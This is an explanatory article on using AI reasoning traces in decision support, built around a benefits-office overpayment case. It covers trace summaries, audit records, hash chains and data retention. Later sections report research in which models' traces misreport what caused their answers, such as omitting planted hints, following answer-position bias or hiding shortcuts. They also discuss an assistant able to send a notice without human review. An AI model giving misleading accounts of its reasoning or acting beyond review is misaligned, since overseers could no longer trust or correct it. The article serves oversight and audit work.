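# Preserving AI reasoning traces in decision support while leaving the decision to the person

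## Reasoning traces, decision support and who decides

AI decision support is the use of artificial intelligence to help a person make a decision while leaving the decision to that person. The software may summarise a file, score an application, flag an exception, recommend a next step or draft the resulting letter. The trade publication TechTarget describes how an AI tool used in hiring can interview a candidate, write the transcript, and summarise and score the answers before a recruiter looks at anything. The recruiter still makes the final call, but may rely on the summary and the score without checking what the candidate said.

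Many such assistants run on reasoning models, which are language models that generate working text before answering a question. That text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can help an auditor or a manager find out later how a piece of advice came about, but it can also sway the person who reads it before deciding. Much of the difficulty in using traces for decision support comes from this combination of effects.

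Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office uses an assistant that reads case files and payroll data. In July the assistant finds that a claimant's wages went up in March while his benefit stayed the same, so the office has been paying him too much. It recommends recovering the overpayment and drafts a notice to the claimant, which it is technically able to send. In its trace, the assistant starts from the payroll figures, finds no report of changed income in the file, and concludes that the claimant failed to report the change. In fact, he reported it to the caseworker by phone in March, but nobody entered the call in the file. Under the office's rules, a report made on time can affect whether he has to repay.

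The call is private knowledge, meaning relevant information that the person has and the assistant lacks. Every figure in the trace matches the file, but the assistant makes a weak inference from "no report on file" to "no report". Only somebody who knows about the call can tell that this inference fails here.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every new token depends on the ones before it. The reasoning trace is ordinary text, generated by the same process as the answer. According to *What Is Reasoning*, a technical essay from 2026, developers train the model to write its working into a scratchpad at the start of its response and then write the final answer. Special markers separate the two. In gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can run, one marker opens an "analysis" channel and another opens a "final"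 channel, and the surrounding software routes the analysis into a separate stream.

Because the answer comes after the reasoning, the model can build on what it has already written. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to the company's Claude models, describes traces that typically contain a restatement of the question, attempts at an approach, checks on intermediate results, and paths that the model drops when they do not work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a range of lengths from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. The upper end would fill dozens of printed pages, far more than a caseworker could read for each notice.

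An assistant that uses tools, such as a search of the case file, generates its reasoning in pieces with actions in between, so "trace first, answer second" is a simplification. *Thinking Mode*, a guide from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, includes a small example. Asked about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the model first writes that it needs the date and calls a date tool. It then works out which day tomorrow is and calls a weather tool. Finally, it writes that the result has arrived and gives the forecast. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a visible response may even begin while the model is still reasoning. The full trace behind one recommendation can therefore consist of several passages scattered through a session.

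Keeping reasoning separate from the answer is also something a model learns to do, and it can fail. *What Is Reasoning* mentions older models that wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool when reasoning was switched off. Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that some Gemini models may still include reasoning-style text in their output after a developer has turned thinking off.

### The full trace, the summary and the after-the-fact explanation

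Three kinds of text can appear on a screen under a heading such as "reasoning", and they can look similar. One is the full trace, which is the working text exactly as the model generated it.

A trace summary is a shortened account of a reasoning trace, usually written by another model. Anthropic states that a separate model produces the summaries for Claude, and that the model doing the reasoning never receives them. A step missing from a summary may therefore have been present in the reasoning. First-person wording can hide this by making the summary read like the model's own notes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the capital of France and the answer is a single sentence, while the summary is a first-person paragraph about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong,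 2026) distinguishes the trace, which is the sequence of tokens before the final answer, from a "reasoning representation", which is the visible form in which a product organises and presents the trace.

An after-the-fact explanation is a justification generated after the answer, such as the reply a caseworker gets by reading the recommendation and then typing "why recover the money?" That reply cannot have contributed to the recommendation. The model may not have its earlier reasoning available when it replies. DeepSeek's interface ignores the trace from an earlier turn if the model called no tool in that turn. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 also left earlier reasoning out of the next turn by default, but GPT-5.6 includes it by default. Whether a later explanation can draw on the original trace therefore depends on the model and its settings, which the person asking will rarely know.

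A reasoning trace can misdescribe what caused the answer, even though the model writes the trace first. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace describes those causes.

Developers differ in which of these texts they release. Organisations that build their own assistants usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The table lists what the developers' APIs returned, according to their documentation in mid to late 2026.

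| Developer and models | Readable reasoning | When the API returns it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | Summary only | On request, for the newer models |
| OpenAI, GPT | Summary only | On request |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | Summary only | On request |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Full trace | By default |
| Mistral AI, Small and Medium | Full trace | When the reasoning setting is high |

The first three developers do return the full reasoning to the customer, but in encrypted form. The encrypted copy lets the model pick up its earlier reasoning when the conversation continues. A benefits office that built its assistant on Claude could store that copy for years, but its reviewers could not read it. If the office's programmers had also never requested the summary, the office would have no readable reasoning.

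The developers' own products also show users summaries of the model's reasoning, though their labels can suggest otherwise. In the Claude app, users can open a "Thinking" section above the response. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, this section contains a summary, which sometimes stops partway with a notice when the company's safety systems have flagged the content as a possible risk. ChatGPT also shows a summary, after a summariser model has screened it for harmful material. Google's Agent Studio, a tool for building and testing assistants, has a "Thoughts" panel. Google Cloud's guide introduces the panel as a view of the "full thinking process" but later describes its contents as summaries.

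### Recommendation, preparation and commitment

What an assistant does with its conclusion matters as much as how it reached it. At the recommendation stage, the assistant proposes an action and gives its reasons, with no effect outside the conversation. In the benefits office, it advises recovering the overpayment. At the preparation stage, it drafts the notice and fills in the sum and the address, but doesn't carry out the action. Commitment is the step that makes the action take effect, such as sending, signing, paying or filing. Here that step is sending the notice, after which the claimant faces a demand for money.

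Rashid (2026), in *From Recommender to Actor*, asks when a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention. The paper offers four criteria: causal efficacy (whether the system can change something outside itself), autonomy (whether it chooses the means or only follows a precise instruction), irreversibility (whether the consequences would be hard to undo) and moral salience (whether the action matters for people, rights, resources or institutions). Sending the notice fairly clearly meets the criteria of causal efficacy and moral salience. On irreversibility, the office could withdraw the notice and apologise, but the claimant would already have read it and may already have paid. Autonomy depends on the set-up, and is much lower if the caseworker pressed the button herself.

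Rashid distinguishes only between advice and action. A draft notice counts as advice, since the claimant doesn't know about it and the caseworker can delete it. It should still have its own name, because it changes the caseworker's remaining work. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to write something new.

Whether an action is a commitment depends on its effect, not on the name of a button or the use of a tool. Looking up payroll data is a tool call, but it isn't a commitment because it changes nothing for the claimant. If saving the draft also put a hold on his next payment, saving would be a commitment, even though it was labeled a draft on the screen.

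Keeping the stages apart protects what Rashid, in the essay *When the Machine Starts to Act*, calls the "human interval between knowing and doing". In that interval, a person can hesitate, notice that a possible action would be wrong or premature, and ask whether to act at all. An assistant that retrieves the file, reasons about it and sends the notice in one run removes that interval, and the caseworker would learn of the decision only when the claimant complained.

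### What authority requires

If the assistant instead stops before sending and shows the caseworker two buttons, "approve" and "reject", she has a formal right to say no. But this alone does not give her authority, which is the power to accept, change or reject what the assistant proposes, with the time and information needed to use it.

The power to change a recommendation matters because the right outcome is often neither approving it as it stands nor rejecting it. The caseworker may want to add the phone call to the file and have the assistant reassess the case, or to recover only part of the sum. If the screen allows only yes or no, she has to choose between approving a notice she thinks is wrong and rejecting it, which leaves the overpayment unresolved. A rule requiring a supervisor to confirm every rejection but no approvals would also narrow her authority, even though she would keep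 the formal right to decide.

It is easier to take away a reviewer's time than her right to decide. If her queue allows only a minute per case, she can still reject the recommendation, but she cannot search the call log to back up her memory, and an unsupported objection is hard to defend.

The person making the decision needs to see the evidence behind a recommendation and be able to check the original records. TechTarget says that AI often affects the middle of a decision and leaves the end to a person, who may then see only the software's version of the case. A checkpoint can pause the work for review, but TechTarget warns that this oversight can become a rubber stamp if the reviewer does not understand the evidence behind the recommendation.

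A trace can supply some of this information, but only from the material the assistant had, which won't include the phone call. To have authority, the caseworker therefore also needs a practical way to add what she knows and have it affect the decision. She can use that authority fully and still agree with the assistant, as when she checks the records, remembers no call and approves the notice. But if she approves it because the reasoning looked thorough and she forgot the call, that is overreliance, which means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong.

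### Keeping a trace and showing it

If the notice goes out and the claimant appeals, a reviewer may want to know six months later why the office demanded the money. The trace is useful evidence because it lists the records the assistant retrieved and includes the step from an empty field in the file to the conclusion that the claimant was at fault. The reviewer can compare it with other evidence and is under no pressure to send anything. Together, the trace and the phone company's log of the March call suggest that a missing note probably caused the error.

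For the caseworker in July, the same sentences were an argument. They led step by step from the figures to recovery, and nothing in them suggested a call. Reading such a text can pull a person towards its conclusion, even when it is wrong. This tension is hard to remove through design, because the detail and order that help a reviewer follow the steps afterwards can also make the case look closed to the person who still has to decide it.

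Keeping a trace and displaying it are separate choices. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for people who run its open models, reserves the full trace for analysis and safety research and advises showing end users a summary instead. The data format has separate fields for the summary and the full text, so software can store both and display only the summary. OpenAI's reasons are that the raw text may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. It does not mention the effect on the reader's judgement, but storing the full trace without displaying it would also help protect that judgement.

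Hiding the whole trace can also keep useful information from the person deciding. When Anthropic first gave Claude a visible thought process, it showed the raw text, partly because it expected this to make answers easier to understand and check. The company has since moved to summaries, but that reason still applies in the benefits office. The trace states that the file contains no report of changed income. That line is probably the most likely to remind the caseworker of the phone call, and she would never see it if the screen showed only the recommendation and the finished notice.

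## What to record about an AI-assisted decision, and how

If the claimant appeals, someone at the benefits office has to justify the demand for money to someone outside it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor owes a forum an explanation and a justification, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the caseworker and her office are the actor, and the appeal reviewer is the forum. The assistant can't take the actor's place, because it faces no consequences and anything it writes in January about its advice in July is an after-the-fact explanation. The reviewer has to rely on evidence that someone kept at the time.

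According to Brandes, someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The contents must also be true, but the decision doesn't have to be right, since an accurate record of a wrong decision allows a reviewer to find the error.

### Audit trails and decision records

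Most office software already keeps logs. If the caseworker had approved the notice, the log might contain four lines:

- 09:02 Assistant generated recommendation, case 4471
- 09:06 User opened case 4471
- 09:07 User approved notice
- 09:07 System sent notice

This is an audit trail, a list of system events with times and users. It shows that the caseworker approved the notice a minute after opening the case, which is a useful hint about how closely she looked. But it doesn't show which records the assistant searched, whether the screen showed that the report of income was missing, or what the caseworker believed. TechTarget calls the fuller account a "decision trail". It covers the evidence available, what the AI did with it, what the reviewer saw and then accepted or changed, which policy applied, and who owned the outcome. A decision record is that account, stored for one decision.

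*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a security team trying to reconstruct an agent's actions from logs that are unstructured, incomplete and scattered across systems, with no guarantee that they are unaltered. In the benefits office, the payroll query might be in one system's log, the model's output in a second and the caseworker's click in a third. Giving all three the same decision number would let a reviewer link the records.

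*Brain API* (2026) reports a small test comparing a structured decision record with the log of an ordinary checker, which receives one proposed action and admits or rejects it. Of six questions that an auditor might ask, all six could be answered from the record and two from the log. The log had no information about alternatives, because the checker never received any. The test favours the record, since the paper's own system produced it and the questions were also the paper's own. Still, an approval log for the caseworker would have the same gap, because it would also hold one proposal and one verdict.

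No standard format seems to cover the whole record. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reports a search that found more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions, including formal standards, industry formats and academic proposals. One extends AuditEvent, the log entry defined in the health-data standard FHIR, to clinical AI. According to the paper, none of the formats combined a decision's context and logic with its timing, its quality indicators and a record of human overrides. The paper proposes its own schema, so the search may have been biased toward finding a gap. An office can still use an established format for system events and link its decision records to those events.

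Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes requiring an agent to submit a structured statement of its goal, the basis of its reasoning and its confidence before each action. A separate component would log the statement, let the action proceed if policy allows, and then check whether the action matched the statement. Any mismatch would go to a person. The document is not a standard but an internet draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and its stated expiry date passed in late November 2026. Logging the statement before the action is still sensible, because the agent then can't invent it afterwards to excuse what it did.

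### What the record should contain

The office should first record the inputs. It should store the payroll figures and file entries as the assistant received them, or link to a fixed version, because the figures in a live database will change. It should also record searches that found nothing. In this case the argument depends on an empty search result, and a reviewer needs to know whether the assistant searched the call log or only the benefit file.

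The record should identify the exact model version, since a product name can cover several models, and include the instructions the office gave it. If those instructions told the assistant to treat a missing report as a failure to report, the error began with the office. The record should also include the model's settings. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes an "effort" setting that changes how much the model reasons, and the default differs between models. If the record omits this setting, a reviewer can't tell whether the office had asked for quick or careful work.

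The next field holds either the full trace or the trace summary, with a label saying which. People often confuse the two, and the right label isn't always obvious. Some newer Claude models also write progress updates, short notes for the person watching the assistant work. According to Anthropic, when a customer requests summaries, the API returns these notes in a form that the customer can't distinguish from summarised reasoning. Such text should therefore be labelled "summary or progress update". No label can establish whether the text correctly describes what caused the answer.

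Tool calls need their own field, with the parameters, result and time of each call. The surrounding software should write this field, not the model. A reviewer can then check the trace against it. If the trace mentions checking the call log but the software recorded no such lookup, the trace is wrong on that point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log tool calls and their outcomes alongside reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions.

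The office should also keep exactly what the screen displayed. If the assistant's warning was in a collapsed panel, a record of the output alone would suggest that the caseworker had read it, even if she never opened the panel. A stored copy of the screen, with a note of which panels she opened, is better evidence of what she knew, though it can't show what she took in. The copy also helps establish what text she approved, but tying an approval to exact content takes further design.

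Offices are most likely to leave out the field that records the caseworker's own judgement before she saw the assistant's advice. Without it, an approval could mean that she had reached the same conclusion independently or that she went along with the assistant. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a group of fields for human overrides, which it treats as evidence of independent human judgement. But an override only documents independence when the caseworker disagreed. A sentence written before she sees the advice also documents it when she agrees, though writing it takes some of her time.

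The caseworker then records the final decision and the reason for any change. That reason may include private knowledge, so the field should accept a fact and its source as well as a choice from a menu. The form should require a short reason whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees, because requiring one only for disagreement makes agreeing quicker.

Brandes lists ten questions that a record must answer, some of which go beyond these fields. One is what the decision does not establish. The next official who opens the file can easily read a demand for repayment as a finding of dishonesty, and stating explicitly that it is not one guards against this. Another is where and on what grounds someone can challenge the decision.

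The record below is for a version of the case in which the caseworker remembers the phone call. The office overpaid the claimant by $160 a month from March to June.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 4471, 14 July, 09:02 to 09:31 |
| Question | Should the office recover benefit overpaid since March? |
| Inputs and sources | Payroll extract and benefit file, both as of 14 July (copies attached). Search of the file for a report of changed income: no result. Call log: not searched |
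| Model and instructions | Exact model identifier from the provider; office instructions, version 12; effort setting "medium" |
| Reasoning | Trace summary (attached). Full trace held in encrypted form only |
| Tool calls | Payroll lookup, file search, draft saved; parameters, results and times attached |
| Displayed | Recommendation to recover $640, draft notice, trace summary in a folded panel, which the caseworker opened (copy of screen attached) |
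| Judgement before seeing the advice | "Wages up, benefit unchanged, so probably overpaid. I think he phoned about this in spring." |
| Final decision | Do not send the notice. Add the call to the file and reassess |
| Reason for the change | The call log shows a call from the claimant on 11 March. Nobody had noted it in the file |
| Decided by, and under what rule | The caseworker, by name; overpayment rules in force on 14 July |
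| Does not establish | That the claimant owes nothing, or that he failed to report |
| Challenge | Appeal to the review panel; address and deadline attached |

The same fields would help to explain a mistake. If the caseworker had mentioned the call in her first judgement but still approved the notice, a reviewer would suspect that the assistant's advice had led her to disregard what she knew. If the call appeared nowhere in the record, she had probably forgotten it before she read the advice. The office might change the screen in the first case and how it records phone calls in the second.

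Faults in the assistant may show up only across many records. If it regularly treats an empty field as a failure to report, an auditor with two hundred cases can see the pattern, while someone reviewing a single case sees only a weak inference. Cobbe, Lee and Singh, whose work Brandes discusses, also ask which records each earlier stage needs, from commissioning a system onwards. Those records would include the office's own tests of the assistant before buying it.

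### When a complete form is empty or false

A form with the right fields doesn't guarantee a useful record. Brandes tested this with three invented records and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of required fields and their types. Brandes made 164 variants of the records, each with a single defect. Automatic validation rejected all 51 variants that were missing a required section. It accepted the other 113, whose defects included blank answers and rules that cited evidence missing from the record. It also accepted a record with no content for the claim, the rule, the limits or the route of challenge. Because Brandes designed both the schema and the defects, the counts don't estimate how often real records fail, but they show what this kind of check can't detect.

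Stricter checks can require text in every field and confirm that the record dates from within a day of the decision, but they can't distinguish a specific reason from a stock phrase. Published records suggest that stock phrases are common. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and they file these statements in a public database. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform had applied, even though the form asked for reasons. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact figure is less certain than the general picture.

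False records are harder to catch. If a caseworker wrote that she had checked the call log when she hadn't, no test of the record alone would reveal it. Detecting the falsehood requires outside evidence, preferably a second record kept by a party the office doesn't control, such as the phone company's log.

Timing matters for a similar reason. A reader cannot tell an accurate record written weeks later from a rationalisation. Brandes borrows this point from US administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted.

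### What providers return and how long they keep it

The office has less control over the model's reasoning than over anything else in the record. With Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it can read at most a summary, and even a requested summary may be missing. Google's *Gemini thinking* says this can happen after a simple question. OpenAI's older o3 models also sometimes omitted them, particularly when the request included tools, according to a staff reply in the developer-forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*.

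An empty summary field can therefore mean that the office never requested a summary, that the provider returned none, or that the model hardly reasoned. The software should record whether it requested a summary, whether one arrived, and the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Google both report. If the count is 3,000 and the summary is blank, a reviewer at least knows that the model produced a substantial trace.

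*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, describes the encrypted copy of the full trace as a random-looking string. The copy has limits even if the office only wants to continue a conversation. Anthropic's models can read the encrypted reasoning of only certain other models, and for some models the copy works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. On Anthropic's newer models, the API also checks whether anyone has changed the earlier messages. Anyone who stores an encrypted copy should store the complete conversation with it and expect the copy to become useless if the office changes models.

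If the office sends the copy back and asks the model to write out its reasoning, any reply will be new text written after the decision. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such a request, and they have a specific refusal category for it.

An organisation in this position can still keep the inputs, the instructions, every tool call and result, the recommendation, the summary and the token count. It can also have the assistant briefly state the grounds for its recommendation in its answer, with a reference to the file entry behind each one. A reviewer can check this statement against the file, though it isn't the trace. If the organisation needs the full trace, it can choose a model that provides it, such as gpt-oss or DeepSeek's.

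An organisation also should not treat the provider's storage as its archive. The table gives the default retention periods in the developers' documentation, most of it from autumn 2026. Its sources are OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and Google's *Data logging and sharing* and *Interactions API*, the last of which covers a newer way of calling Gemini.

| Developer | Default retention of API data | Exceptions and options |
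|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days; responses from its main API at least 30 days | Some stored conversations last until the customer deletes them; approved customers can have zero retention |
| Anthropic | No prompts or outputs for most models; 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | Flagged content up to 2 years; zero retention on request for most models |
| Google (Gemini API) | Developer logs up to 55 days; stored interactions 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier | Customers can shorten the log period to 7, 14 or 28 days; saved datasets have no set period |

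An Anthropic help page from June 2026, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, is worded more loosely and commits the company to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Under either wording, an appeal that arrives after six months comes too late to rely on any of the three developers' default copies, so the office has to save the material itself on the day of the decision.

Anthropic has a beta feature that can automate part of this by exporting records of API activity to a service the customer chooses. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. In OpenTelemetry, a "trace" is the path of a request through a system, so an office that stores these traces may not be storing any reasoning.

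### Why rerunning the model is no substitute

If the original trace wasn't stored, a reviewer who gives the assistant the same file again will probably get a different one. A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, and one different word near the start can change the rest of the text. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. But Anthropic's newer models can't be set to any temperature other than the default, and since an API version of October 2026 the company rejects requests that specify a temperature at all.

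Even with randomness turned off, running the same request on different hardware or alongside different requests can cause small rounding differences, which can change the model's choice between two closely ranked words. The model may also have changed or been withdrawn by the time of the appeal. Once somebody adds the March call to the file, the assistant works from different evidence, so its new answer shows little about July.

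An office that runs an open model on its own machines can hold more of these conditions constant by keeping the same weights, software and random seed. Repeated runs are useful even when they can't recreate the original. If the assistant recommends recovery in eleven runs out of twenty on the July file, the advice was close to a coin toss, and the caseworker should have known that.

A reviewer can repeat some parts of a decision exactly. *Brain API* reports that its test re-derived the system's choice from the record alone in all 10 decisions. That worked because the rule was simple (take the highest-ranked option that passed the policy) and the record included the ranked options. In the benefits office, anyone can recompute four months at $160. The record should list which parts a reviewer can repeat and which parts nobody can, such as the trace or the caseworker's memory.

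### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

Stored evidence also loses value if someone can quietly edit it. A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a short string that works as a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same string, any change gives a different one, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A hash chain uses these properties to tie each record to all the earlier ones:

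hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record at position i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀.

| Position | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant recommends recovery and drafts a notice for $640 | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁) |
| 2 | The caseworker stops the notice, citing the March call | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂) |
| 3 | The call log confirms the call and the office reassesses the case | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃) |

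In September a manager, embarrassed that nobody had noted the call, removes the mention of it from the second record. An auditor who recomputes the hash of h₁ and the altered record gets a string that doesn't match the stored h₂. If the manager replaces only h₂, the third entry fails, because h₃ depends on the old h₂. But the hash function is public, so the manager needs no secret to recompute h₃ too, and does so. Every link now matches, and nobody can detect the edit from the chain alone.

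The rewrite can be detected only if someone else has a copy of the original h₃. The office could send its latest hash every evening to the appeals body or to an outside timestamping service. A SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long and contains nothing readable about the case. This protects only entries made before the last copy was sent, so an entry written and altered on the same afternoon would go undetected. The *Decision Trace Schema* paper also lists an older design, the Schneier-Kelsey secure audit log, which adds secret keys that the machine keeps changing and erasing, so someone who breaks in later lacks the keys needed to rework earlier entries.

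A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, and it can't reveal an event that nobody entered. Brandes cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing. The *Five-Plane* paper describes its evidence records as "complete by construction", which is true at most for decisions that pass through its software. The March phone call never passed through software that could have logged it as evidence in the case, and even a perfect chain from July onwards would lack it.

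### The costs of keeping traces

A trace often contains a lot of personal data. The one in this case includes a claimant's name, his wages and the wrong conclusion that he failed to report a change. If that conclusion is in the ordinary case file, another official may later mistake it for a finding. The office should store traces apart from the case file, mark them as unverified working text, restrict them to people reviewing or auditing a decision, and log each access. It can usually delete them sooner than the rest of the record, for example when the time for appeal has run out, unless the law requires longer storage.

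If the hash chain contains the trace itself, deleting the trace leaves an entry that nobody can verify. The office can instead put only the trace's hash in the record and keep the text elsewhere, so the chain can still be verified after the text is deleted. The office should add a long random value to the text before hashing, and delete that value along with the text, so that nobody can confirm a guess at what a short trace contained.

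A raw trace can also reveal confidential material, such as the assistant's private instructions. In a benefits office, these might include the thresholds that trigger a fraud check. The office can deal with most of this by giving the claimant an edited copy and restricting access to the full version. Zero retention reduces what the provider keeps, though not always completely. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* states that if an assistant uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the prompts and outputs for 30 days and the customer can't switch this off. An office with a stricter retention arrangement depends more on its own archive, because the provider keeps less.

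A court may order the office to disclose any record it keeps. Traces are a particular risk because they include possibilities that the model raised and then dropped. A line such as "this could be fraud" would look bad in front of a judge, even if the model abandoned the idea two sentences later. Keeping no traces would avoid that risk, but the office would lose evidence that could clear its caseworker, and the claimant would lose the evidence of the weak inference. A deletion schedule that the office sets in advance and applies to every case is easier to defend. When a dispute begins, the office has to suspend the schedule for the records concerned. Legal requirements can also override a provider's deletion period. OpenAI, responding to The New York Times's demands for user data in a lawsuit, said that it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it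 to keep them.

How much to keep depends on the decision. For a demand for money, keeping the full record until the appeal period ends seems justified. For routine advice that doesn't affect anyone's rights, the inputs, the output and a sample of traces may be enough.

Staff may also change what they write because they expect the log to be reviewed. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified entries. A caseworker who knows that her supervisor will compare her first judgement with the outcome has a reason to write "needs review" every time. The office can reduce that pressure by barring the use of first judgements in performance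 ratings and by having software record whatever doesn't need her input, such as times, screens and tool calls. It can also check a sample of entries against outside sources like the phone log, which would catch both invented and forgotten calls.

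## What a trace can show about how the model reached its answer

Suppose the office ran an open model and stored the full trace behind July's advice. The appeal reviewer can judge the argument in the trace, including its weak inference, from the text alone. It is harder to establish whether that argument led the assistant to recommend recovery. The caseworker might have typed "I doubt he ever told us" into her request, and the assistant might have gone along with her and written the argument to support her view.

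*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), separates the plausibility of an explanation (whether people find it coherent) from its utility (whether it helps them do what they need to do) and its faithfulness. Reading a trace carefully tells the reviewer a lot about its plausibility but little about its faithfulness, which researchers test by experiment.

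### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the answer. A faithful explanation can leave out any internal computation that made no important difference. They break this definition into four conditions.

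Causal relevance applies to single steps. A step is causally irrelevant if the model would still give the same answer with that step replaced by its opposite. In the benefits case, someone could test this by changing "the file contains no report" to "the file contains a report from March" and checking whether the assistant still recommends recovery.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds up the sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy that sum into its last step and answer 32, without mentioning the line. The earlier steps are all correct, but the answer came from the planted text.

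Completeness means that the trace discloses every critical cause. Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law. The paper says that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly, but then counts it among conditions that are jointly necessary. Not requiring soundness suits an audit better. If the assistant inferred "no report" from "no report on file", its reasoning was unsound, but a trace that includes this step is an accurate account of a bad decision, which is what the reviewer needs.

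### Three ways a trace can mislead

A model can justify an answer with reasons that didn't determine it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues call such a trace actively misleading because it describes a process that didn't produce the answer. A reader can still weigh the reasons as an argument, but they aren't evidence of why the model chose B.

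A model can also make a mistake in its trace and then carry on as though it hadn't. In the triangle problem, it might calculate the third side as 16 cm and two lines later add "the hypotenuse length of 13" without having corrected the figure. The final answer is right, so some computation outside the text must have repaired the error. Barez and colleagues consider this kind of trace partly useful, because the answer is correct even though the steps may not be. This failure is also the easiest to catch, because the steps visibly contradict each other, as they would in a trace that put the claimant's overpayment at $460 and ended with a notice for $640.

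An unstated shortcut is much harder to see, since the whole text can be coherent. Researchers who examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the result, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one. That reply was an after-the-fact explanation, not a trace, but Barez and colleagues also cite competition mathematics problems where the trace itself contains a nonsensical leap and still ends in the correct solution. They call a trace with an unstated shortcut useful under validation, because it leaves something out but need not be false. An assistant might produce such a trace if it recommends recovery because the case resembles thousands of other overpayment cases, and then writes out a neat comparison of the payroll figures.

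These failures all come from how language models compute. Many parts of the model work in parallel, and several routes can lead to the same answer, but the trace is a single sequence of text. When Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. A trace may describe one route correctly and still be a poor guide to what would have changed the answer.

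### The hint test

The most common experiment plants a cause that the tester knows about and checks whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure:

1. The tester gives the model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, say A.
2. The tester picks one of the other options at random, say C, and puts a sentence in front of the question stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
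3. The model answers again. If it doesn't switch to C, the tester drops the question, because the hint had no visible effect.
4. If it does switch, another language model reads the trace and judges whether the hint appears there as part of the reasoning.

The test measures how often the trace mentions the hint when the model switches its answer. Only the hint changed between the two attempts, so a trace that gives only other reasons for choosing C has left out a cause of the switch. A sentence such as "I doubt he ever told us" in the caseworker's request would be the same kind of hint, though nobody would have put it there as a test.

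In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and those of DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. People still quote these figures, but both models are now old. *Lie to Me* tested a range of open reasoning models in March 2026 and reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open models, and 56.9% for OLMo-3-7B-Think. OLMo's traces were about four times as long as GPT-OSS's (a median of 3,818 tokens against 951), but across all the models, length wasn't consistently related to faithfulness. The results show that a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another's. The higher rates don't establish a trend, because the models tested aren't newer versions of those that Chen and colleagues tested.

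The same experiment compared the trace with the answer a user would see. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. Even so, an organisation that had stored only this model's answers would have lost every sign of the hint. A short statement of reasons in the answer is therefore a weak replacement for the trace.

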